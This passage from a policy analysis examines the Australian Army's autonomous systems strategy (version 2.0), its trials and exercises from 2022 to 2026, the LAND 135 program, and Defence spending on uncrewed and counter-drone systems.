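The clearest improvement on trust is the phrase "verifiable-by-design". In 2018 the Army had said that it might need Australian-derived AI instead of a "black box". In 2022 it added that the AI might also need to be verifiable by design, presumably meaning that developers build it so that others can check how it behaves. This partly closes the gap in the earlier argument, which had relied on where the software came from. But the Army did not define the phrase or explain how anyone would do the checking, and it still said only that it "may require" such AI.

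Two other changes are less reassuring. In 2018, the Australian Army said that a machine without a network or human back-up controls must be able to continue operating or shut down. Version 2.0 requires only that it "selectively operate", which could include shutting down, though this is no longer mentioned explicitly. The Army also, oddly, removed a statement that it expected people to remain central to decision-making in the long term. It may still have expected this, as it still defined these systems as ones that carry out tasks and goals set by humans.

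The Army also did not explain how it would measure trust. It planned experiments in realistic conditions to check that systems were reliable, robust and usable, but it gave no acceptable failure rate, number of trials or pass mark. It could publish its method even if some of those numbers need to stay secret.

Vine had gone further two years earlier. Defence usually verifies a system by giving it a set of inputs and confirming that it responds as designed. That works for an automatic machine with fixed rules. An autonomic machine may respond differently as its data changes, and an autonomous one may choose a new way to reach its goal, so passing a test once proves less. Vine proposed judging such machines by whether they consistently produce valid results across a range of scenarios. He also wanted Defence to keep checking them in service and to train soldiers alongside them, so that users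 trust them neither too much nor too little.

That is a better starting point, but it still lacks numbers. If a driverless carrier avoids every obstacle in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and that limit applies only in conditions like those of the test. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the carrier's task, such as hauling water in a training area or driving among soldiers on foot.

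### Law and ethics

Version 2.0 kept the Army's commitment that every weapon would comply with Australia's obligations under international law. It strengthened the passage on Article 36 reviews, the legal checks on new weapons, calling them "essential" rather than "important" and adding that they apply "irrespective of autonomy". It also added a commitment to follow UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The foreword dropped "ethically" from the 2018 aspiration to "ethically leverage" emerging technology, but given these commitments, the omission is weak evidence that the Army cared less about ethics.

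Version 2.0's treatment of the hard questions is more worrying. It names LAND 135 as the implementation plan the Army had promised in 2018, but still leaves open the rules of engagement, test criteria and responsibility for failures, which the Army said it would explore during development. The Army had previously declined to comment on whether armies with fewer people at risk might go to war more readily. It now recognised the debate but took no position.

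Under the Army's new approach, experiments would inform policy and law as well as follow them. There is a good case for this, because officials cannot write sensible rules for a machine that nobody has used. A trial may show, for instance, that an operator sees too little through the camera to identify a person. The danger is that the people who want the machines will help decide what is acceptable, after the Army has already spent money on them. Defence's Strategic Policy Division kept the lead on these issues, working with the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. This provides some check, but setting clear limits before each trial would provide a better one.

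### How large an advantage?

The Army's stated vision was to "create and maintain competitive advantage" for its future land force. It called the technology a potential "offset", a way for a smaller force to cancel out a rival's superior strength, and cited *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy* (Wyatt and Galliott, 2021). The Army commissioned that study through its own research scheme, but Wyatt and Galliott were more guarded than the Army's strategy.

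Wyatt and Galliott assessed Australia's security environment, resources, military organisation, public opinion and ability to develop its own way of fighting with these machines. They concluded that an offset was achievable over the medium term if the government invested more in local industry and Defence became more willing to take risks. They thought Australia was unlikely to lead the world but could adopt the technology quickly enough to stay ahead of its neighbours.

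That lead is probably easier to create than to keep. An offset works only while rivals lack the same technology, much of which comes from civilian industry, making it cheaper for everyone. Wyatt and Galliott therefore saw a "limited window". They noted that Indonesia's army was about ten times the size of Australia's and that its defence spending had risen by 122 per cent between 2008 and 2017. The Army repeated its 2018 warning about opponents catching up but did not explain how it would keep its own advantage if they did.

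Better tactics might give an army a longer-lasting advantage than better machines. Wyatt and Galliott gave the example of German tanks in the Second World War. Some were technically inferior, but they beat their opponents because the Germans had fitted them with radios and combined them with other arms. Wyatt and Galliott thought Australia's ability to develop its own methods was "uncertain", and worried that the Army's 2018 strategy borrowed too much from Britain and the United States. Version 2.0 repeats both of the 2018 strategy's quotations from the British concept note. LAND 135 could still produce more Australian methods, since soldiers would test machines in their own terrain and for their own tasks.

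In the early 2000s Defence adapted an American idea about fighting through computer networks and renamed it "multidimensional manoeuvre". According to Wyatt and Galliott, it had no meaningful effect on what Defence bought, and they saw little sign that newer guidance on autonomy was having more effect. They recommended concentrating on smaller machines, each with autonomy for a particular task, to fill gaps the Army had already identified. The Army instead called its strategy "technology agnostic" and listed possible uses under all five aims without ranking them.

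## From demonstrations to Defence spending priorities, late 2022 to 2026

Two months after version 2.0 appeared, RICO took its robot dogs to Land Forces, a defence industry exhibition. It had experimented with them for four years, but according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Expo showcases dogs of war* (2022), it used them there to draw in visitors and talk about its other projects. One of these was the M113, for which engineers had shrunk the control equipment so that soldiers could operate four carriers from one vehicle. An army that wants robots to add mass gains little if every uncrewed carrier needs a crewed one to control it.

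### The June 2023 demonstration

On 7 June 2023, the Army fired a remotely operated gun from a remotely driven vehicle for the first time, at the Puckapunyal training area in Victoria. The date comes from *Technological leap*, a notice on the website of AIDN, a defence industry association. RICO included the firing in a mock attack that combined several of its projects.

In the scenario described by the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the commander had a troop of crewed tanks, a platoon of infantry in armoured vehicles, optionally crewed M113s, ground robots and many drones. Dozens of drones watched the enemy position while a second group jammed the enemy's communications. The M113s, with nobody aboard, moved into position to give covering fire. More than 200 armed drones then attacked from above, and the crewed tanks and infantry advanced. Robots went in to clear the last 300 metres,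 and a convoy with some driverless vehicles brought supplies and collected casualties.

The demonstration had no real enemy, and the 200 armed drones existed only in simulation. In theory, the robots would have used AI to tell dead, wounded and surrendering soldiers apart, but on the day people steered them by remote control. Recognising a surrender may be the hardest task in the scenario, since the laws of war forbid attacking someone who has given up, and the demonstration provided no evidence that a machine could do it.

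Soldiers also drove the M113s and operated their guns remotely. One said it was like driving on an Xbox. Captain Balazs Bauer, who commanded the combat team, said that soldiers in one control vehicle could operate up to three M113s from as far as five kilometres away, whereas RICO had mentioned four vehicles in October. EX2's *Army fires live weapons from autonomous vehicle* repeated these details, but despite its headline, the M113s were only "remotely operated", the lowest level on the scale in version 2.0. EOS, which makes the weapon station, later announced that an uncrewed M113 had successfully engaged targets at 300 and 600 metres at Puckapunyal, as Kajal (2024) reported for Janes.

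That month, RICO ran a convoy of the driverless trucks on a public road, which the Australian Department of Defence's *Staying ahead of the game* (2023) called a first for Australia.

### A regiment for experiments

By 2024 the Army had made the 1st Armoured Regiment its full-time experimentation unit. Earlier trials had lent machines to ordinary units for a few weeks, so soldiers had little time to get used to them. A permanent unit can learn how to maintain the machines and when they fail.

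The regiment's first major activity was the Land Autonomous Systems and Teaming Demonstration, held at Puckapunyal from 15 to 26 September 2024. Dougherty's *Remote mini-gun and Hawkei remote weapon station evaluated at autonomous systems trial* gives these dates and links the event to the Army's 2022 strategy. AIDN used the same name for the June 2023 event, so the 2024 demonstration was probably the second in a series.

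The event had two main parts, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). In the first, a group of drones carried out what RICO's new director, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, called an autonomous reconnaissance and strike mission. In the second, soldiers worked with optionally crewed vehicles and fired live ammunition at small drones. Lieutenant Colonel Jake Penley, who commanded the regiment, said the event kept a "human in the loop". Neither officer explained at what point a person approved each strike, which is the most important detail for judging how autonomous the mission was.

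One gunner reported hitting three drones out of five and blamed the misses on gun stoppages. Any reported result is welcome, but with so few targets the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, assuming each attempt was independent. Penley fairly described the event as a "visualisation activity" for senior leaders.

In mid-2025 the regiment used its machines in a 3rd Brigade battlegroup near Townsville during Exercise Talisman Sabre. The Army now called the converted M113 a Modular Robotic Vehicle and armed it with a heavy machine gun or a minigun. Soldiers could drive it and fire its weapon from up to 1,000 metres away, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Bauer had mentioned a much longer range of five kilometres, though the control equipment may have been different. The soldiers also flew first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using a headset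 that shows the drone's camera view. Major Tom Fisher said these could travel up to 20 kilometres and carry explosives.

Fisher acknowledged the main problem, which was that the vehicles' communications depended heavily on terrain. They had worked on the dry plains of South Australia but struggled in the thick vegetation around Townsville. He said that even a failure was "still a win" because it showed the limits of the equipment. That is true of an experiment, but this limit is serious because the Army expects to operate in the islands to Australia's north, where the vegetation will often be at least as thick.

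After the exercise, the regiment was to evaluate whether the equipment should go to the wider Army. The M113s were still in trials in August 2026. McHerron (2026), in *More than just uncrewed*, wrote that fully autonomous systems were still elusive. Australian Defence Magazine expected the M113s to return to Talisman Sabre in 2027, by which time the Army will have experimented with them for eight years.

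The regiment's largest recent exercise was Black Prince 3, held at Cultana in South Australia in May 2026 with other Australian units and New Zealand soldiers. It ended with a simulated attack in which the battlegroup detonated two Jaeger ground vehicles, or similar sacrificial machines. The battlegroup also used single-use attack drones, and a heavy-lift drone simulated supply drops. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that the radios formed a mesh, in which each radio can relay signals from the others, with a satellite link for longer distances. The network was secure but unclassified, so soldiers could connect commercial robots quickly. The network may prove more useful than any one robot, because the Army will need to replace the robots as technology changes. The department's account did not cover how the mesh performed under jamming.

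### What the Army has bought

Small drones are closest to regular use. A photograph caption in Ferguson (2026), *Uncrewed systems across the battlespace*, calls the Vector AI one of the Army's "new" drones. The 1st Armoured Regiment flew Vector drones on reconnaissance missions at Black Prince 3. Neither account gives the number bought or the units that will get them, so it isn't clear how widely the Army uses them.

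The record for ground robots is thinner. In late 2024, Shephard Media's *Australian Army experiments with UGVs, but seeks understanding before proliferation* reported that the Army had not bought any at scale. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* states that delivery of uncrewed air and ground systems for the Army began in March 2026, but does not name the systems or give quantities.

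The ground system most likely to be in regular use is the Ground Uncrewed System (GUS), made by Outlook Industries. Arthur (2026), in *Thales Australia whips together armed UGV in just 6 weeks*, wrote that the Army was already using it to watch remote coasts. He wrote that the Army had tested, or was still testing, the M113s, a tracked vehicle called Warfighter, and two small expendable vehicles, the Jaegar-C and Banshee. There is no public evidence that the Army has put an armed ground system into operational use.

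Brigadier Ben McLennan, who commands the 3rd Brigade, told Arthur that his soldiers could soon practise breaching minefields with expendable robots. A robot would drag a tube of explosives across the minefield, and the soldiers would then detonate the explosives. The 2018 strategy proposed much the same use, which is appealing because the robot only has to work once and doesn't need to make difficult decisions.

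### RICO, LAND 135 and version 2.0 today

By July 2026, RICO had been renamed Army Advanced Capabilities. According to the Australian Army's *AID26 Industry Briefing* (2026), Penley, by then a colonel and the office's director, told companies on 10 July that this was "simply just a name change" and that nobody would mind if they still said RICO. The new name reflects a wider remit, although RICO had been working on quantum technology and batteries for years.

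In 2023 the government approved LAND 135, the project for carrying out version 2.0, and set up a land autonomy body inside RICO to study how much autonomy each task needs, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. By July 2026 the project had moved out of Army Headquarters into an Army Autonomy Program run by the Vice Chief of the Defence Force's organisation. A second program, for land combat and autonomy, remained in Army Headquarters and covered drones, ground robots, soldiers' equipment and some logistics.

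Penley explained that a program has a delivery manager and access to approved funding. RICO had lacked both when it wanted to spread a successful technology across the Army, and he admitted that procurement rules had sometimes made doing so difficult. His account supports the criticism that the handover from RICO to the people who buy equipment was the weak point of version 2.0. The new arrangement should help, but the people running the programs still have to choose robots over other purchases.

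He also acknowledged that, even after four years of demonstrations with swarms and control vehicles, one person could usually operate only one machine, and occasionally several. He called some of the capabilities "pretty nascent".

The office also planned more formal tests. For Army Innovation Day 2026, it asked companies for robots cheap enough to use in large numbers in coastal warfare, and offered the selected companies field trials with the 1st Armoured Regiment in November. Lieutenant Colonel Jordan Zahra said the office would collect data under the Army's testing rules and write a report on each system, which could inform decisions about what to buy. This is a clear improvement on earlier trials, but it has a weakness, because companies would help choose the measures. Zahra assured them that the Army was not designing an experiment "for you to meet". Giving companies this role makes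 sense for immature technology, but such a report should not count as proof that a machine is ready for soldiers.

The public record does not show whether version 2.0 still guides RICO's work, or whether the Army has withdrawn or replaced it. The Australian Army's *Land Capability Division* (2023), a November 2023 guide to the organisation, lists delivering version 2.0 as the first of RICO's core outputs. The office's current public page, the Australian Army's *G58*, does not mention version 2.0 and refers instead to the National Defence Strategy, the government's overall defence policy.

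### The money for land robots

In its April 2026 spending plan, the government set aside A$12–15 billion over ten years for autonomous and uncrewed systems, with up to A$8.1 billion for air, A$4.5 billion for sea and A$2.4 billion for land. The Department of Defence noted in its overview that this money is already included in other parts of the program, so it does not add to the total of about A$425 billion. Autonomous and uncrewed systems account for roughly 3 per cent of the program, and land systems for at most 16 per cent of that share.

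The land figure and the 2020 plan's provision for autonomous vehicles measure different things, so the much lower land figure does not necessarily mean that funding was cut.

| | 2020 plan | 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A$7.4–11.1 billion | Up to A$2.4 billion |
| Category | "Future Autonomous Vehicles" | Autonomous and uncrewed systems for land, probably including the Army's small drones |
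| Period | Two decades, to 2039–40 | One decade, to 2035–36 |

If the Department of Defence had spread the 2020 money evenly, it would have spent A$3.7–5.6 billion per decade, well above A$2.4 billion. But it did not promise to do so, and large purchases could still come after 2036. The 2026 program also includes A$7–10 billion for "combat vehicle systems", which officials did not break down and which might include some uncrewed vehicles. The government probably plans to spend less on land robots than it planned to in 2020, but these figures cannot show how much less.

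The 2023 Defence Strategic Review is part of the explanation, because it changed what the government wanted from the Army. The Army was to concentrate on coastal operations in the north and on long-range strike, so landing craft and missiles became more important. The government also settled on 129 new infantry fighting vehicles, enough for one mechanised battalion. However, Colonel Robin Smith, then RICO's director, told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that the review had highlighted the "potentially transformative impact" of robots.

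Planned spending on crewed vehicles suggests that robots were not singled out. In 2026 the government planned A$5.5–5.8 billion for the Redback, its chosen infantry fighting vehicle, which is about 2.4 times the upper limit for land robots. The ratio in the 2020 plan was almost the same. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some of the Redback money has already been spent, but it fits a general shift away from land combat vehicles better than a loss of faith in autonomy.

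The 2024 program provided A$330 billion for Defence overall over a decade, up from around A$270 billion in the 2020 plan. According to Open Forum's *Send in the drones*, the 2026 money for uncrewed and autonomous systems was A$2–5 billion higher than in the 2024 strategy, which implies an earlier figure of about A$10 billion. That increase covers air, sea and land, so it does not show whether the Army's share rose.

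Most of the Army's planned spending on uncrewed systems is also still unapproved. The 2026 program includes A$1.5–2 billion for "uncrewed tactical systems", but the government had approved only A$42 million of it, compared with A$4.8 billion for the Redback. Defence can revise or cancel unapproved spending when it updates the program every two years. The table of land spending does not give a separate budget for LAND 135.

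### ASCA and the defence against drones

The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) is the Defence body that pays companies and researchers to develop priority technologies quickly. The government set it up in mid-2023, according to InnovationAus' *ASCA head Emily Hilder exits in operational shakeup*. In 2025 ASCA moved from Defence's science group to the Vice Chief's organisation, which now also runs LAND 135. The 2026 program gives ASCA up to A$4.3 billion over ten years, far more than RICO ever had.

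ASCA organises much of its work into "missions", which normally last no more than three years and have performance targets. One of these, Talon-Strike, is meant to give the Army a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target. In October 2025 ASCA gave the Australian company Innovaero A$20.8 million to certify and deliver the munition.

Mission Syracuse deals with enemy drones. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government to invest up to $7 billion in counter drone defence* (2026), ministers announced A$21.3 million for AIM Defence to improve Fractl, a portable laser that burns through drones, and A$10.4 million for SYPAQ to develop an interceptor drone. The laser is meant for swarms of small drones and the interceptor for larger ones. ASCA will connect both to the control system from LAND 156, Defence's main counter-drone project. An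 operator could then use one system to detect a drone and choose how to stop it.

Counter-drone defence is probably the most urgent part of the new spending for the Army, because cheap drones threaten its soldiers whether or not it has robots of its own. The government has budgeted up to A$7 billion for it, nearly three times the upper limit for land robots. The Army shares this money with the Navy and Air Force, and the budget also covers the protection of bases and public events. Defence had delivered the first systems to all three services by April 2026.

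RICO may have helped at an early stage. CONTACT magazine's page of news about the office, *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Implementation and Coordination Office (RICO)*, includes a test of the Fractl laser at Puckapunyal in May 2024, almost two years before the Syracuse announcement. The timing suggests the test may have led to the contract, but does not prove it.

### The Army's strategy or the wars?

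LAND 135 is the best evidence that the Army's strategy influenced spending. The government approved the project the year after the Army published version 2.0, and it is now part of a permanent program with access to money for wider purchases. This is an achievement, though a small one beside a program of A$425 billion.

Elsewhere, the spending priorities mostly just resemble the strategy. The Army and the government both wanted large numbers of cheap systems, domestic suppliers and protection from drones, but so did many other armed forces. Defence did not mention the strategy in the 2026 program's chapter on the Army's equipment. The biggest uncrewed projects belong to the other services, and there is no sign that an Army document led to them. They include the Air Force's Ghost Bat, a combat drone that flies alongside crewed fighters.

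The government instead attributed its expanded spending to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the 2026 program, officials wrote that these wars had shown how cheap, expendable systems could gain an advantage over larger and more expensive platforms. Ministers also cited the wars when they announced the counter-drone money. This explanation is credible for counter-drone defence, where the government more than doubled its planned spending. However, the wars cannot explain the government's initial interest in uncrewed systems, because it had announced a fleet of uncrewed vehicles in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

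They also do not fully explain how the government divided the money. The smaller uncrewed systems most like those used in Ukraine receive A$2.2–3.1 billion, about a fifth of the total. More than half could go to the air domain, where Ghost Bat is the main project. Ministers acknowledged in the Syracuse announcement that Australia's geography had driven a focus on larger drones. That focus is reasonable for a country surrounded by long stretches of ocean, but it means the lessons of Ukraine have shaped the government's case for drones more than its choice of which to buy.
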